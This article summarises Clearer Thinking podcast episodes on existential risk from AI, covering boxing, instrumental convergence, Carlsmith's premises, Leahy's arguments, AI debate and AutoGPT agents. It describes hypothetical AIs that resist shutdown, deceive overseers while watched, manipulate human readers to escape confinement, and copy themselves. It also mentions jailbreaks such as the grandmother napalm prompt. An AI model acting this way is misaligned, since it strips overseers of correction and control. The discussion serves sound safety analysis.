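# Clearer Thinking podcast episodes on existential risk from advanced AI

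## The podcast and its first episodes on AI risk, 2021

*Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* is an interview podcast that began in 2020. Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur who founded the organisation Clearer Thinking, usually talks with one guest for an hour or more. *Thought-provoking episodes from 6 months of our podcast* (Muir, 2021) describes the podcast's subjects as ranging from psychology and self-help to philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence. More than a dozen episodes concern existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced systems wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its future potential.

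Clearer Thinking's sixth episode, *THINKERS Workshop*, is dated October 14, 2020. By May 2026 the podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 311 episodes of *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg*. The show publishes transcripts, which are useful but can contain errors, such as "Boston" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Clearer Thinking's *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), Greenberg explained that he asks guests to imagine they are chatting in a coffee shop, tries to get them off their rehearsed speeches, and returns to whichever point he thinks is most important to the question. He invites people whose ideas he thinks are worth discussing, whether or not the ideas are correct, so an invitation is not an endorsement. However, most of the guests below work or campaign on AI risk for a living, and the selection leans towards people worried about that risk.

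| No. | Date | Guest | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | March 11, 2021 | Roman Yampolskiy | Can anyone control a superintelligence? |
| 44 | May 23, 2021 | Robert Miles | Why is it hard to give an AI safe goals? |
| 163 | June 22, 2023 | Connor Leahy | Could AI destroy civilisation soon? |
| 187 | December 7, 2023 | Darren McKee | Why do people fail to imagine the risks? |
| 194 | January 25, 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | What would it mean to align AI with human values? |
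| 207 | April 2024 | Joep Meindertsma | Should developers pause? |
| 217 | July 4, 2024 | Kat Woods | Could society slow AI development, and how? |
| 221 | August 2, 2024 | Adam Russell | Is there a middle ground between doom and optimism? |
| 271 | July 17, 2025 | Gabriel Alfour | Which AI dangers matter most, and can institutions cope? |
| 273 | July 31, 2025 | Anthony Aguirre | Can an AI be both autonomous and controllable? |
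| 279 | September 11, 2025 | Kristian Rönn | How does competition drive an AI arms race? |
| 284 | October 16, 2025 | Nate Soares | Would superintelligence kill everyone? |
| 312 | May 23, 2026 | Malo Bourgon | Could an international agreement protect us? |

Greenberg stated his own view in the earliest of these, Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021). He called himself substantially more concerned about AI than most academics. He thought disaster was very hard to rule out, though he did not predict it, and he put AI with pandemics among the dangers that humanity spends too little on. He could not say whether superintelligence was ten years away or a thousand, and this uncertainty made him more nervous. He thought people who gave it essentially no chance within twenty years were overconfident. He also worried that the owner of an obedient machine might use it to make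 billions on the markets, then use the money and the machine to break into governments.

### Orders, boxes and advisers

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, including science and strategy. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses a stricter definition, under which it must outperform every human in every domain. He told Greenberg that he began his research believing superintelligence could be controlled, but gradually lost that belief as each ingredient of a solution turned out to be impossible or very likely impossible in practice. He arranges the options for control by who makes the decisions, ranging from a machine that carries out a person's orders to one that decides everything itself.

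Orders to a machine fail the way wishes do in genie stories. A machine told to cure cancer might kill everyone who could get it. Greenberg objected that anything so clever would know what you meant, just as a friend you ask for a drink knows not to bring poison. Yampolskiy replied that the friend is still guessing whether you want a Coke or vodka. This is a weak reply because the wrong drink does little harm, and Greenberg turned to the more important question of how much harm a wrong guess can do. Google also guesses what people mean, and its wrong guesses do little harm.

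Two months later, Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, gave a better answer in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). Miles said that such a system's goal is written in code, not given as an English sentence for it to interpret, and that nobody knew how to write the code for "work out what this person means, then do that". A machine might therefore understand a wish perfectly well and still aim at something else. This is called misalignment, which means that an AI pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. Miles was speaking eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Language models have since become good at working out what people mean, which rules out the cruder stories about machines taking wishes too literally, but a model can still understand an instruction without being disposed to follow it.

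Greenberg next raised confinement, or "boxing", in which the system can only print text on a terminal. Yampolskiy replied that the isolation ends as soon as somebody reads the text, because the machine can then manipulate the reader. Greenberg readily agreed. He pointed out that human hackers can achieve a lot by phoning an office and claiming to be technical support. He had also heard of an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory so fast that neighbouring bits flip too, whatever the software permits. He attributed this to quantum effects, but he seems to have meant Rowhammer, which relies on electrical interference between memory cells. Yampolskiy concluded that a proof of safety covers only the escape routes its author thought of. That is a little too strong, since a proof covers everything its assumptions cover, but Rowhammer is a good example of engineers relying on an assumption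 they did not know they were making.

Miles came to the same conclusion about boxes. He said ordinary software can work for years despite having many flaws because nothing inside it is looking for them, whereas a misaligned general system would be. Restricting the machine to answering questions does not help much either. Yampolskiy pointed out that people can phrase anything as a question, including how to take over the world, and can turn a good answer into money or weapons.

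Yampolskiy's "ideal advisor" knows what is good for you and acts on it without asking. By then, he says, you have given up control by definition, perhaps for good, since there may be no way to take the power back. If the machine consults you first, it still controls the facts you base your decision on. He concludes that under every arrangement people are either unsafe or not in control. Part of this is true only because of how he uses the word "control". Someone who hands their affairs to an honest solicitor has also given up control in his sense and may be perfectly safe. His point that there may be no way to take the power back is still a serious one.

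### Why goals are hard to specify

Yampolskiy had heard sceptics suggest that a very intelligent machine might be good without anyone having to make it so. Greenberg answered by pointing to clever sociopaths and to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yampolskiy granted that societies seem to have grown kinder as they advanced, but he did not consider the trend a guarantee.

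Miles explained the difficulty with an idealised agent called a utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every possible state of the world a number, and it takes whichever action it expects to lead to the highest number. If that number is the balance of a company's bank account, the maximiser can almost always sacrifice something else for a slightly higher balance, because time, money and matter are limited. The company's owner cares about staying alive, her family and the law, but the function includes none of these, so the maximiser sacrifices them. Miles said that protecting the twenty things you value most would still leave the twenty-first at risk. Greenberg gave a real example from a boat-racing video game, in which an AI found that it could collect unlimited points by circling in one spot and never finished the race.

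Greenberg then proposed remedies, and Miles took them in turn. Why not cap the goal, so that the machine wants a million dollars and no more? The utility is now the smaller of two numbers, the balance *M* and a million:

*U* = min(*M*, 1,000,000)

Yet an agent in an uncertain world maximises expected utility, which stays below a million as long as there is any chance of falling short. Suppose a modest plan has a 99% chance of reaching the million and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected utility is 990,000. A plan to seize a billion, for a safety margin, might reach the million with 99.9% probability, which gives 999,000. So the machine seizes the billion, or builds device after device to check that the money is really there.

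One proposal for a goal that nobody can write down is to have the machine learn it. People would rate many outcomes, and engineers would use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, to train a network to predict the ratings. Miles objected that the predictions can be wrong for outcomes unlike the rated examples. In a similar failure, researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice to a picture that a network had classed as a panda with about 60% confidence, and the network then classed it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. An AI that searches for the outcome with the highest predicted rating is in effect searching for such errors. Miles connected this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

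Yampolskiy doubted that human preferences were a good target for AI. He said that predicting what people like works for today's narrow systems and produces Facebook feeds that lead viewers from one flat-earth video to the next. A machine could instead work out what people would want if they were wiser and better educated, but he argued that someone who likes beer and the circus has no reason to care that this wiser person might prefer wine and the theatre. Greenberg suggested that errors would average out over many raters and ratings. Yampolskiy answered that for everyone who wants one thing, somebody wants the opposite, which shifts the discussion from errors to conflicts. Averaging does reduce mistakes about what people want, but it cannot settle conflicts between them, which are a political problem that humans have even without AI. Yampolskiy suggested giving each person a private virtual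 universe, though he admitted that whoever ran the computers would then control all of them.

The guests disagreed about debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Yampolskiy expected the AIs to try to sway the judge through psychology, as lawyers do with juries. Miles was more hopeful, because a person who could never check a long proof can still check the one line that a hostile expert says is wrong.

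Another idea was to tell the machine not to change the world too much. Miles imagined a robot fetching tea under this rule. It spares the vase in its way, but it also tries to stop a colleague from making coffee, because she is changing the kitchen. One fix would be for the robot to compare the world with how things would have gone had it done nothing. But doing nothing is not safe for a car already travelling at seventy miles an hour. And if the robot's owner asked only for a cup of tea, the robot would prefer her to stay thirsty, as she would have been without it. Greenberg added that moving a glass one foot along a table is trivial, while moving a person's head one foot is fatal. To tell large changes from small ones, the machine must already know what people care about, which was the original problem.

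### Instrumental convergence

The tea robot also serves for the argument on which most of the later episodes depend. It runs as follows:

1. The robot has one terminal goal, something it pursues for its own sake: a cup of tea on the desk.
2. It is a general system, so its picture of the world includes its owner and its own off switch. AlphaGo, the program that beats every human at the board game Go, has no such picture. Pulling its plug is not a Go move.
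3. The robot is about to knock over a vase that nobody told it to spare, and its owner runs for the switch.
4. It predicts that if she presses the switch there will be no tea. It therefore prefers any action that keeps her from pressing it.
5. A cleverer robot sees this coming. It walks round the vase as long as she can reach the switch, and goes straight through once she cannot.

A robot that wanted to cure cancer or collect stamps would have the same reason to stay on as the robot in the tea example. Instrumental convergence is this tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. Miles compared such means to money, which is useful to both a stamp collector and a marathon runner. He counted resources, freedom of action and keeping one's present goals among them. A parent would refuse a pill that would make her perfectly content if she killed her children, because she judges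 the offer by the values she has now. An AI would have the same reason to resist an engineer who tried to correct its goals.

This example illustrates several terms used in the later episodes. Power-seeking is when an AI gains or keeps resources and influence, against its overseers' wishes, as a means to its aims. The robot in step 5 shows deceptive alignment, or scheming, because it behaves well under supervision in order to pursue other aims later. To do that reliably, it must notice when someone is testing it, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Its owner would like corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Greenberg had already raised the obvious remedy with Yampolskiy, which is to program the machine not to mind shutdown, but he pointed out that it might then build a copy that carries on with the task after the original stops.

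Miles conceded that nothing in the real world behaves like a utility maximiser. The argument shows which actions would serve a goal. Whether a given system would take them depends on how far ahead it plans and what other goals it has, and has to be tested by experiment.

Greenberg also asked, on behalf of listeners, why anyone should build general systems when narrow ones are safer. He answered in part that general systems are more useful and that well-funded people were already working on them. Miles added that if careful developers abstained, careless ones would build general systems first. Greenberg disliked this reasoning because it leads to an arms race when several groups each decide that they cannot trust the others. Miles named a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties can each take a risky step alone and the one that takes it has probably misjudged. Greenberg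 gave the example of twenty governments each deciding whether to alter the atmosphere to counter global warming. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do it is about 64%.

By the end of the conversation, Greenberg felt as though he had been watching people try to build perpetual motion machines, but he noted that altruistic humans exist and nobody needs protecting from them. Miles agreed that the hope lay in a system that has the right goals from the outset and doesn't need to be contained. The comparison is limited, since no altruist has yet been vastly more capable than everyone else. Miles put some faith in methods that use an AI to help oversee its own development, because these might make a system both safer and more capable, and a safe design that performs worse than its rivals will lose to them. When Greenberg asked Yampolskiy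 for promising lines of research, he said he hadn't seen any and that, in his experience, each paper solves one problem and uncovers ten more.

### Joe Carlsmith and the six premises

In August 2021 Greenberg interviewed Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford. In Clearer Thinking's *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt* (2021), they discuss utopia, guilt, meditation, consciousness and whether it is good to create happy people. Neither man mentions AI, although Carlsmith had recently written one of the most careful arguments for AI risk.

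Greenberg pressed Carlsmith hardest on the value of creating people. Carlsmith thinks that it matters a great deal to bring someone into a wonderful life, much as he is glad that his parents did it for him. Greenberg asked whether a vast number of barely happy simple creatures would then be better than a smaller number of flourishing people. Carlsmith called this one of the most serious objections to his view and gave a stronger version, in which enough mildly contented lizards could outweigh a hell. He had no full answer, but suggested imagining puppies instead of lizards to see some appeal in the other side. Greenberg then asked about a man who creates workers for his coal mine and excuses himself because their lives are just worth living. Carlsmith replied that once the workers exist, the man can treat them better and does wrong if he doesn't. Greenberg also wondered whether humans were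 capable of resolving the big philosophical questions, and Carlsmith wanted to avoid irreversible steps and leave room for wiser successors. Anyone who shares Carlsmith's views will count extinction as the loss of all the later lives as well as the deaths.

The argument about AI comes from Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, not the podcast. Carlsmith summarised it for a Harvard audience in March 2022, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. It concerns systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand the world well enough to see how having power would affect those objectives, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

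| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in misaligned ways than ones that would, yet look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use fail this way and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
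| The failure grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives two main reasons for the third premise. The first is Goodhart's law again, since a system that aims for high marks from a human judge can earn them, deceive the judge, or in the extreme case seize the judge's arm and press the button. The second is that training selects for behaviour and may instil drives that differ from the training target. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want sex, food and status, and they use condoms. Nate Soares built on the same analogy in 2025. A proxy drive is a tendency that a system learns because it matched the target in training, but that can diverge from the target elsewhere. Carlsmith says people might use a dangerous system because developers are racing each other, because one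 party takes risks that affect everyone, or because the system hides how dangerous it is. The fifth premise does not require a single machine that improves itself overnight. Carlsmith observes that humans, rather than chimpanzees, came to be in charge without any one human taking over.

Treating the first premise in the table as certain raises the total only to about 8%. Setting the third at 100%, as Yampolskiy very nearly would, raises it to about 13% if Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, though someone so pessimistic about control would presumably raise the later ones too. Readers who are worried and readers who expect doom differ mostly over whether failures would be caught and contained.

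By March 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%, mostly because he had grown more worried about the second to fifth premises. He did not claim the figure was precise, and in some moods his estimate was 40% or more. Some reviewers of the report put the probability of doom by 2070 at 70% or 80%, while others put it very low.

He also had a doubt about the method. People are reluctant to be very confident of any single premise, and if they give each one a cautious probability, the answer shrinks as the number of premises grows. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve multiply to 7%, even if the twelve only divide the same story into smaller steps. Someone who splits a 40% premise in two should give each half about 63% so that the product stays the same, but few people adjust their estimates like that in practice. The calculation also covers only one path to catastrophe,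 and Carlsmith says that one should raise the total to account for scenarios that do not fit the premises.

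## Arguments that the danger is near, 2022 to early 2024

Carlsmith's argument concerned dangerous systems that developers might build by 2070. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, guests on the podcast began to argue about dangers that might arrive within years instead of decades.

A month before the release, Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, how much he worried about the dangers of AI. Sutskever said he spent quite a bit of time thinking about them, and that a very capable system could have an impact in an "epic negative direction", either because people misused it or because careless design led to outcomes nobody intended. He also gave a reason to expect a lot from language models, which learn by guessing the next word of a text. To guess the murderer's name well on the last page of a detective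 story, a system must have followed the plot. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, was less impressed by language models. In Greenberg's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), he described them as statistics about which words go together, with no logic and no way of changing themselves, and he saw no risk of one directly taking over the world. He feared a runaway in which an AI slightly cleverer than any human designs a better successor, which does the same, until perhaps six hours later a machine is a million times cleverer than anyone. He thought AI of that kind was maybe twenty years away, though he had heard people say five, and Greenberg replied that twenty years was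 not very long.

Rutt listed five other risks: police states that rely on today's AI, an economy that exhausts the planet faster, people who hand AI so many decisions that they forget how to make them, computers and power plants that crowd out living things, and lives further removed from reality. Greenberg added a scenario he had heard from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which competing AIs gradually take over organisations until people no longer run society. Rutt also expected programmers to build larger systems around language models, adding memory and other parts the models lack. Three weeks later, another guest said he expected systems of this kind to end the world.

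### Connor Leahy's argument

The guest was Connor Leahy, head of the AI alignment company Conjecture and a founder of EleutherAI, an online community devoted to language models. Greenberg (2023), in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, asked him why the danger was near, and Leahy gave an argument that comes down to four steps:

1. Intelligence gives control. Humans go to the moon and chimps don't, and the chimps have no say in what happens to the planet.
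2. Machines can become much more intelligent than people. A human brain is only so large and runs on 20 watts.
3. Whatever such a machine aims at, resources will help and people may be in the way. This is instrumental convergence again. Leahy imagined an AI with a taste for obelisks that digs up mountains for the stone and clears away the humans who object, much as dam builders flood an ant colony without hating ants.
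4. Nobody can check the machine's aims in advance, because a neural network is a list of billions of numbers and nobody can read its reasons from them.

Yampolskiy and Miles had covered most of the first three steps in 2021, but Leahy put much more weight on the fourth. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but training finds a network's numbers automatically, and Leahy said that "we have no idea" how the resulting systems work. When Greenberg suggested that this was an exaggeration, Leahy softened it to "basically no idea" and granted that researchers could draw some graphs and trace some vague connections. But he said they could not explain why GPT had given a particular answer, or repair it. He cited the blogger Scott Alexander's point that OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and Twitter users got round their safeguards in two hours.

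Leahy thought the problem was solvable, perhaps in ten years if the best physicists dropped string theory and worked on it. So his argument is about whether AI's abilities will grow faster than people's understanding of it. The fourth step also needs more support, because people learn a good deal about a dog without reading its neurons, and engineers can learn about a network by testing it. Leahy answered that trying a system out is fine for a chatbot that may say silly things, but not for a powerful agent that writes code and manipulates people. He is right if a single failure could be fatal, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

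### Greenberg's objections

Leahy gave two reasons why a dangerous AI would not be switched off. The old one was that the AI would prevent it, like Miles's tea robot, which in Leahy's version fetches coffee and stops its owner from pressing the off button. The new one was that people won't press the button. Companies' share prices depend on putting AI everywhere, and hobbyists run open models on their own computers. Greenberg added that if 90% of companies fitted an off switch, the other 10% would still be a problem.

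Darren McKee, who had just published a book on superintelligence, compared AI to the internet in Greenberg's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). The internet has no kill switch, hospitals and commerce depend on it, and a switch would be a target for terrorists. Greenberg thought the comparison too mild, since an intelligent agent may have its own reasons to subvert you. The coffee robot argument assumes a machine that plans against its owner, whereas Leahy's newer answer assumes only ordinary commercial motives. Leahy's answer is easier to believe but proves less, because a company that keeps a profitable product running through a few scandals might still turn it off once it started killing people.

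Greenberg raised with Leahy, as he had with Yampolskiy, the idea that a really intelligent AI would know what we meant. By 2023 Leahy could use ChatGPT as an example. It can describe fairly well what its makers intended, but a user with the right prompt can still get it to do something else. Leahy said that it knows what they intended and that the question is whether it cares. The example supports his distinction between knowing and caring, but he also granted that ChatGPT was helpful and polite in many situations, which is some evidence that training can instil the intended behaviour as well as knowledge of it.

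Greenberg then asked why an AI would pursue a goal so much harder than people do, since someone who wants money is not usually willing to end all life on earth to get it. Leahy replied that most people put in a certain amount of effort and then settle for what they have. He expected AI to be more like speedrunners, who devote enormous ingenuity to finishing a video game a little faster, because developers train it for high scores and have no reason to make it lazy. Greenberg thought instead that people have many drives, which hold each other in check, so even an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world to win a race. Leahy said that was because the athlete cares about the world. When he asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest for a gold medal, Greenberg said that of course the athlete would.

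Leahy and Greenberg both ended up saying that people are relatively safe because of the other things they care about, not because they lack ambition. Leahy thought it possible to build an AI that dislikes killing people, but said nobody knew how. Greenberg added that such an AI would also need to dislike everything else that could end civilisation.

Another objection is that people have long predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Leahy answered by citing a 1903 New York Times article that said human flight was millions of years away. It appeared about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, though he remembered the gap as forty days. He said that anyone who judges a technology by other people's past mistakes is certain to be wrong when it finally arrives. Greenberg pointed out that such people would often be right before then, and compared them to a chicken that is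 right every day about not being slaughtered, until the last day. The record of failed prophecies deserves some weight because it shows how easily people convince themselves, but it deserves less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

Greenberg's last objection of this kind was that smaller disasters would come first and people would act on them. Leahy called it sociopathic to hope for deaths, but Greenberg had only asked whether there would be a warning. Leahy's better reply was that experts had warned of a pandemic for twenty years and governments still reacted to COVID far too late. He said you can only react too early or too late to anything that grows exponentially. McKee said much the same about pandemics and claimed that the world was no better prepared for the next one. Greenberg said he doubted that McKee really believed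 this, and McKee changed his answer to "mixed".

The response to COVID was late rather than absent. A late response is fatal only if the damage is quick and irreversible. Greenberg raised this worry with McKee, saying that a model's abilities might jump so suddenly that tests designed for its predecessors would no longer work. McKee suggested that developers write down what they expect a model to be able to do before training it, and that those who turn out to be badly wrong get less freedom to build the next one. This would show which developers were guessing, but the first bad guess could be about the model that does the damage.

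### A thousand von Neumanns

Greenberg asked Leahy for one concrete path from a future AI agent to the end of the world. Leahy was reluctant, because people who find a flaw in one scenario tend to dismiss the whole danger. He asked Greenberg to imagine an AI as able as John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, but with no need for sleep and no mercy. Somebody runs a thousand copies at ten times human speed and tells them to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought the copies would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war.

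Greenberg saw a large gap between making money and ending the world, and he suggested considering smaller steps in between. He asked whether the thousand could make a billion dollars, whether they could use it to make another 100,000 like themselves, and whether the 100,000 could build a drone army. He found each step plausible and was alarmed at how quickly they escalated.

He gave no probabilities, but it is worth trying some. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the steps before it have succeeded. The chance of all three is

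0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. As with Carlsmith's premises, steps that each look likely can make a chain that is little better than a coin toss.

Leahy replied that there are many routes. The AIs might build drones, release a pathogen or turn people against each other through social media. He said he couldn't predict which, just as he couldn't predict Magnus Carlsen's next move in a chess game that Carlsen was sure to win. Alternatives raise the total probability only where they replace a weak step. If the AIs had three independent options for the last step, each with an 80% chance, at least one would work 99% of the time. The whole chain would still have a chance of only about 63%, because every route would depend on the billion dollars and the 100,000 copies. Leahy can avoid this limit with routes that skip those steps, as he does when he claims that the first thousand would be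 enough.

The chess comparison also assumes too much, because Carlsen starts with the same pieces as his opponent. A decent club player could beat him if Carlsen started without his queen and both rooks. Humans would start with control of the armies and the power stations, and probably with AIs of their own. A drone army also does not amount to human extinction. But few people would board an aircraft with even a 10% chance of crashing, so precaution is justified even at probabilities much lower than these.

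### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's research plan was "cognitive emulation", or CoEm. Leahy first described it as building systems as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg objected that computers already outdo people in some ways, since Deep Blue was superhuman at chess and ChatGPT was trained on more text than anyone alive has read. Leahy then gave a better definition, that the system should solve problems the way humans do. It would combine neural networks with ordinary software, and people would decide what to use it for.

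If you asked such a system for a computer program, it would also give you a reasoning trace listing the decisions behind the program, the evidence for each one and the logical steps between them. You could inspect the basis for any part. The trace was supposed to guarantee that this reasoning had actually produced the program. GPT-4 would also explain its code, but if you deleted the explanation and asked again, you might get a completely different one. Leahy thought the guarantee was possible because science already works this way. No single person understands a whole computer, but engineers had to explain every part of it to one another in words, so no step in its design was beyond human understanding.

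Greenberg doubted that scientists think in such orderly steps, since they often follow hunches and put together the justification afterwards. Leahy largely agreed, and said that neural networks would supply the hunches while the trace would cover how the pieces fitted together. He conceded more than he made it sound, because nobody can read the hunches.

In the January 2024 episode *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?*, Greenberg (2024) asked Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, how anyone could know that an AI's written thoughts had caused its decision. Irving said you shouldn't want them to. Mathematicians guess a result and then write a proof to check it, so the proof is their reason for keeping the result but not how they arrived at it. He expected machines to work the same way. He thought a machine that could think only in language would be too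 weak to have any bearing on the safety of the leading models.

His point also applies to Conjecture, though he was not talking about it. A proof is worth having wherever the idea came from, because a reader can check every line. Most reasoning about the world can't be checked that completely, so it matters a great deal whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

Leahy claimed only that cognitive emulation (CoEm) would keep an AI within known limits, not that it would align it. If you asked an aligned system to shoot you in the foot, he said, it would bring you flowers, while a CoEm system would take off the whole leg. He said that if somebody put the system in a loop and told it to build nanotechnology, the limits would fail and everyone would die. It would therefore need the kind of security states give their weapons, and its owners should use it mainly for research into proper alignment.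 In June 2023 a complete CoEm system was still hypothetical. The leading developers have since taken the opposite approach, building agents from large neural networks whose written reasoning lacks the guarantee Leahy wanted.

### Debate between AIs

Irving's own approach was to make AIs argue. While at OpenAI, he was the first author of the paper that proposed AI debate as a safety method. Debate is meant to fix a weakness in the usual way of training language models, in which people score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This rewards answers that impress people, whether or not the answers are true. In an early experiment at OpenAI, the raters liked long answers, so the model used as many words as the limit allowed and chose longer words. Its answers sounded clever, but the model lost much of its apparent advantage once the researchers corrected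 for length.

In a debate, a second AI earns its reward by finding flaws in the first one's answer. If you ask for the best paper on some topic in psychology, you would have to read all the papers to check the answer yourself. But if a rival AI tries to find a better paper and fails, you have some evidence that the first answer was right. A person can also spend nearly all their time on the weakest part of an argument if the rival has a reason to point it out.

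Greenberg worried that the debating AIs would learn to win by manipulating the judge's emotions, for example by making the judge feel like a bad person for believing the other side. Irving replied that a single AI can already do that when nobody is there to contradict it. He intuitively thought that debate is safer than ordinary human feedback for models of equal ability, but admitted that it might also make the models more capable, which would offset some of the benefit.

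Debate works best on arguments like mathematical proofs, where every step is either right or wrong, which was why Miles had been hopeful about it in 2021. Irving worried more about arguments in which each point adds a little evidence, say 5%, and somebody has to judge the total. An argument like that may contain no false statement for a rival to expose, and people are bad at combining probabilities. He expected machines to become good at this kind of reasoning early and did not yet know how people could supervise it. In the psychology example, the rival's failure to find a better paper means little if the rival is weak, or if both AIs gain from leaving the judge mistaken.

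### The case for speed

In *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (Greenberg, 2023), released a week before Leahy's episode, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman argued that AI should develop faster. He had an interest in the matter because he had co-founded the AI company Inflection and was involved with Microsoft and OpenAI. He gave three reasons. First, AI could put a medical assistant and a tutor on every smartphone, so every month of delay harms people who have no doctor or a bad school. Second, larger models had so far been easier to align than smaller ones, which he called a little better than a hypothesis and a little worse than a proof. Third, the leading companies cared about safety, so slowing them down would help those that didn't.

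Greenberg accepted that larger models might be easier to align, but argued that their failures also become more dangerous. One user had got ChatGPT to give a recipe for napalm by asking it to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story. That recipe was already on the internet, but a better model might help the user make the bomb work, and a later one might order the ingredients and hide what they were for. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as great. Hoffman called this a great point. His own main worry was that AI would help bad actors, and he thought that people who raised other dangers were to some degree trying to get attention.

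Hoffman said too much about superhuman AI was unclear for him to be sure of anything. He saw GPT-4 as a savant that makes people better at their work, and thought people working with AI might outperform AI alone for a long time, perhaps forever. Greenberg pointed out that in chess, a human with a computer was the best player for a few years, but now the human only makes the computer's play worse. Hoffman thought chess was a much simpler problem for computers than most human work. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how long people working with AI will keep their advantage in other fields.

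Greenberg and Hoffman also disagreed about who should lead AI development. Greenberg asked whether a 10% chance of disaster was acceptable. Hoffman answered that somebody would always think so and build the technology, so careful people had to get there first. Greenberg replied that the most worried people think anyone building it is clearly not careful enough. A week later, Leahy said that a company that sees a 10% or 20% chance that its work will kill everyone should lose its keys, like a drunk driver. Hoffman's argument has another weakness. He agreed with Greenberg that free, open models would follow about a year behind the best ones, whoever was ahead. A careful leader would therefore give the world about a year to prepare defences, and only if it stayed careful while racing.

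Adam Russell, an anthropologist who directs the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, wanted to take both the fears and the hopes about AI seriously, an attitude he called "apocaloptimism" in Greenberg's *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024). Greenberg sorted opinion into four camps: people who expect AI to kill everyone, people who expect a near-paradise, people who see AI as just a useful tool, and people who think it is already doing harm through bias and social media. Russell believed that the same measures, such as audits and more transparent systems, would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. When Greenberg asked where the two concerns might diverge, Russell admitted that someone who expects extinction might want to shut everything down, and that a superintelligence might still take people by surprise after they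 had dealt with the present problems. An audit that can detect unfairness in a hiring program might not detect that an AI is behaving well only because it is being watched.

### Leahy's forecast and AI agents

Leahy's reason for expecting all this soon was simple. He predicted that each two years would bring at least as much progress as the two before, and said that anyone who disagreed should explain why it would stop. He was most afraid of programs like AutoGPT, which turned GPT-4 into an agent by running it in a loop. He told Greenberg how it went when he asked for an impressive piece of science:

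1. AutoGPT asked GPT-4 for a plan and a first action.
2. GPT-4 proposed a web search for promising areas of research, and AutoGPT carried it out.
3. AutoGPT put the search results into the next prompt and asked what to do next.
4. GPT-4 chose a link, settled on cancer research and saved a note about some promising compounds to a long-term memory.
5. The loop went on, with more searches and attempts to read papers.

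Leahy had to approve each command from AutoGPT, but a "continuous mode" removed that check. Irving later described to Greenberg an assistant between these two modes, which acts by itself only when it is confident a person would endorse the step, and otherwise asks. AutoGPT's example goal was to make as much money as possible. Leahy did not think this version was dangerous. He thought the remaining problems were a matter of engineering.

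Leahy's forecast of progress has held up well, although he gave no unit for measuring it. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also expected one of three things within a couple of years: agents would kill everyone, governments or others would slow AI down, or some laboratories would have systems that were safe if people followed a long manual. The first has not happened, but he tied it to a threshold of ability that he couldn't locate, so this counts against his timing more than against his argument.

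## Nate Soares on why superintelligence would kill everyone, 2025

Leahy's case rested on the claim that nobody can check a powerful AI's aims. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI risk for over twenty years, thinks the aims of today's systems are already visibly going wrong. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares said that building a superintelligence soon, with anything like modern methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". He said people often mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves attention, when he expects the disaster to happen. He also thinks many people wrongly assume that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous.

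The episode came out on October 16, 2025. In it, Soares says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is due in September, so his examples are from that summer or earlier.

### From training to extinction

Soares says that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". As Leahy had pointed out, nobody writes their behaviour line by line, so if an AI tries to escape during a laboratory test, there is no "escape" line of code to delete. Training keeps whatever scores well, which may be a drive towards a proxy for the intended goal.

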